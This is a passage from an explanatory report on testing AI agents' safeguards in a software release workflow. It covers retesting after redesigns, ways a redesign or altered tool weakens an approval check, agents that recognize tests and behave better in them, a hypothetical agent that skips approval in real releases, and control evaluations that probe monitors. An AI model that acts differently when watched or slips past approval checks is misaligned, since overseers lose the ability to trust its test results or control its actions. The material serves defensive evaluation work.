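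When system failures are rare, a test that better distinguishes safe systems from unsafe ones is more useful than a larger number of weak tests. Kaur gives the example of a procedure that succeeds against an unsafe system 90% of the time and against an acceptable one 10% of the time. If the procedure fails once, that is as much evidence of safety as about 4,400 harmless answers to ordinary test prompts would be in deciding whether the rate of harm is 0.1% or 0.05%.

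### Testing again after a redesign

A test result applies only to the version that the company tested. After a redesign, the company can repeat the coverage search in milliseconds, but the count of clean trials restarts at zero for every part whose behavior may have changed.

A redesign can weaken a check without changing the check itself. Ferrando discusses a rule under which an approval expires after a set number of events, for example six. If the new workflow stops sending routine diagnostic events to the monitor, the monitor counts fewer events between an old approval and the action, and the approval counts as recent. Changing a tool can also weaken a check. *Are You Still the Agent I Authorized?* (2026) warns that an altered tool may do more than its call suggests, so a test has to examine the tool's effects as well as its name.

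Software can start some of these tests automatically. *SchemaCaps* (2026) describes a program that sits between the agent and its tools, applies a rule to every changed tool, and refuses calls to any tool it has suspended. It makes one decision for each changed version of a tool, which typically takes 22 milliseconds.

The deployment token reduces retesting. If the agent can't change the live server or the checkpoint service, the results of the 48-combination test still hold after the workflow is redesigned. But if the redesign gives the agent a new tool or login, the company has to test again for other ways to change the website.

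### When the agent recognizes a test

An agent that recognizes a test may behave better in it than in real use. Needham and colleagues (2025) found that leading models could distinguish records of evaluations from records of real use substantially better than chance, according to *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention* (2026).

Suppose a release agent tries to skip approval in 1% of real releases but never does so when it recognizes a test. The company runs 1,000 tests, and the agent recognizes 900 of them. There is a 37% chance (0.99¹⁰⁰) that it never tries to skip approval in the other 100. The company would calculate an upper bound of 0.3% on the rate of attempts, less than a third of the true rate. Running more tests that the agent recognizes would lower the calculated bound further without adding information.

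*Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports mixed evidence on how much models change their behavior when they recognize a test. Knecht, Florin and Hagendorff (2026) found that recognition had little effect on the benchmark results of open-weight reasoning models. Aranguri and Bloom (2026) found that recognizing a test made one model, Kimi K2.5, refuse more requests, and Schoen and colleagues (2025) found that models took fewer covert actions when they reasoned that they were being tested.

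Searching a model's written reasoning for remarks such as "this is a test" won't reliably show whether it believes it is being tested, because a model may recognize a test without mentioning it. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) describes a model built to study this problem. The model outputs a meaningless marker whenever it believes it is in an evaluation but never says so in words.

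An agent may behave differently if it recognizes a test, so it helps to make tests resemble real work and to audit the records of real releases. Recognition matters much less when testing the live server, because the server applies the same rule to an unapproved version whether or not the agent believes it is being tested.

### If the agent worked against its checks

In a control evaluation, testers assume that an agent will try to do something forbidden and measure whether the safeguards would still hold. Most other tests of an agent measure how often it tries. One team, often with the help of a model, plays an agent that works against its checks, while another team operates the safeguards. The testers count how often a forbidden action succeeds and measure how much useful work the system still gets done.

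On October 22, 2026, METR, which evaluates AI models, reported in *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* that it had found gaps in the system OpenAI was using in July to monitor its internal agents.

Control evaluations avoid much of the problem of recognition, because the testers deliberately try to get past the safeguards instead of waiting for the agent to misbehave. But the result depends on how good the testers and their model are at finding gaps. If the real agent is better at it, the safeguards may pass the evaluation and still fail in use. For the release workflow, the testers should have the same tools and access as the agent and try to get an unapproved version onto a copy of the website. The company should repeat the evaluation when it adopts a more capable model, even if the workflow and safeguards stay the same.
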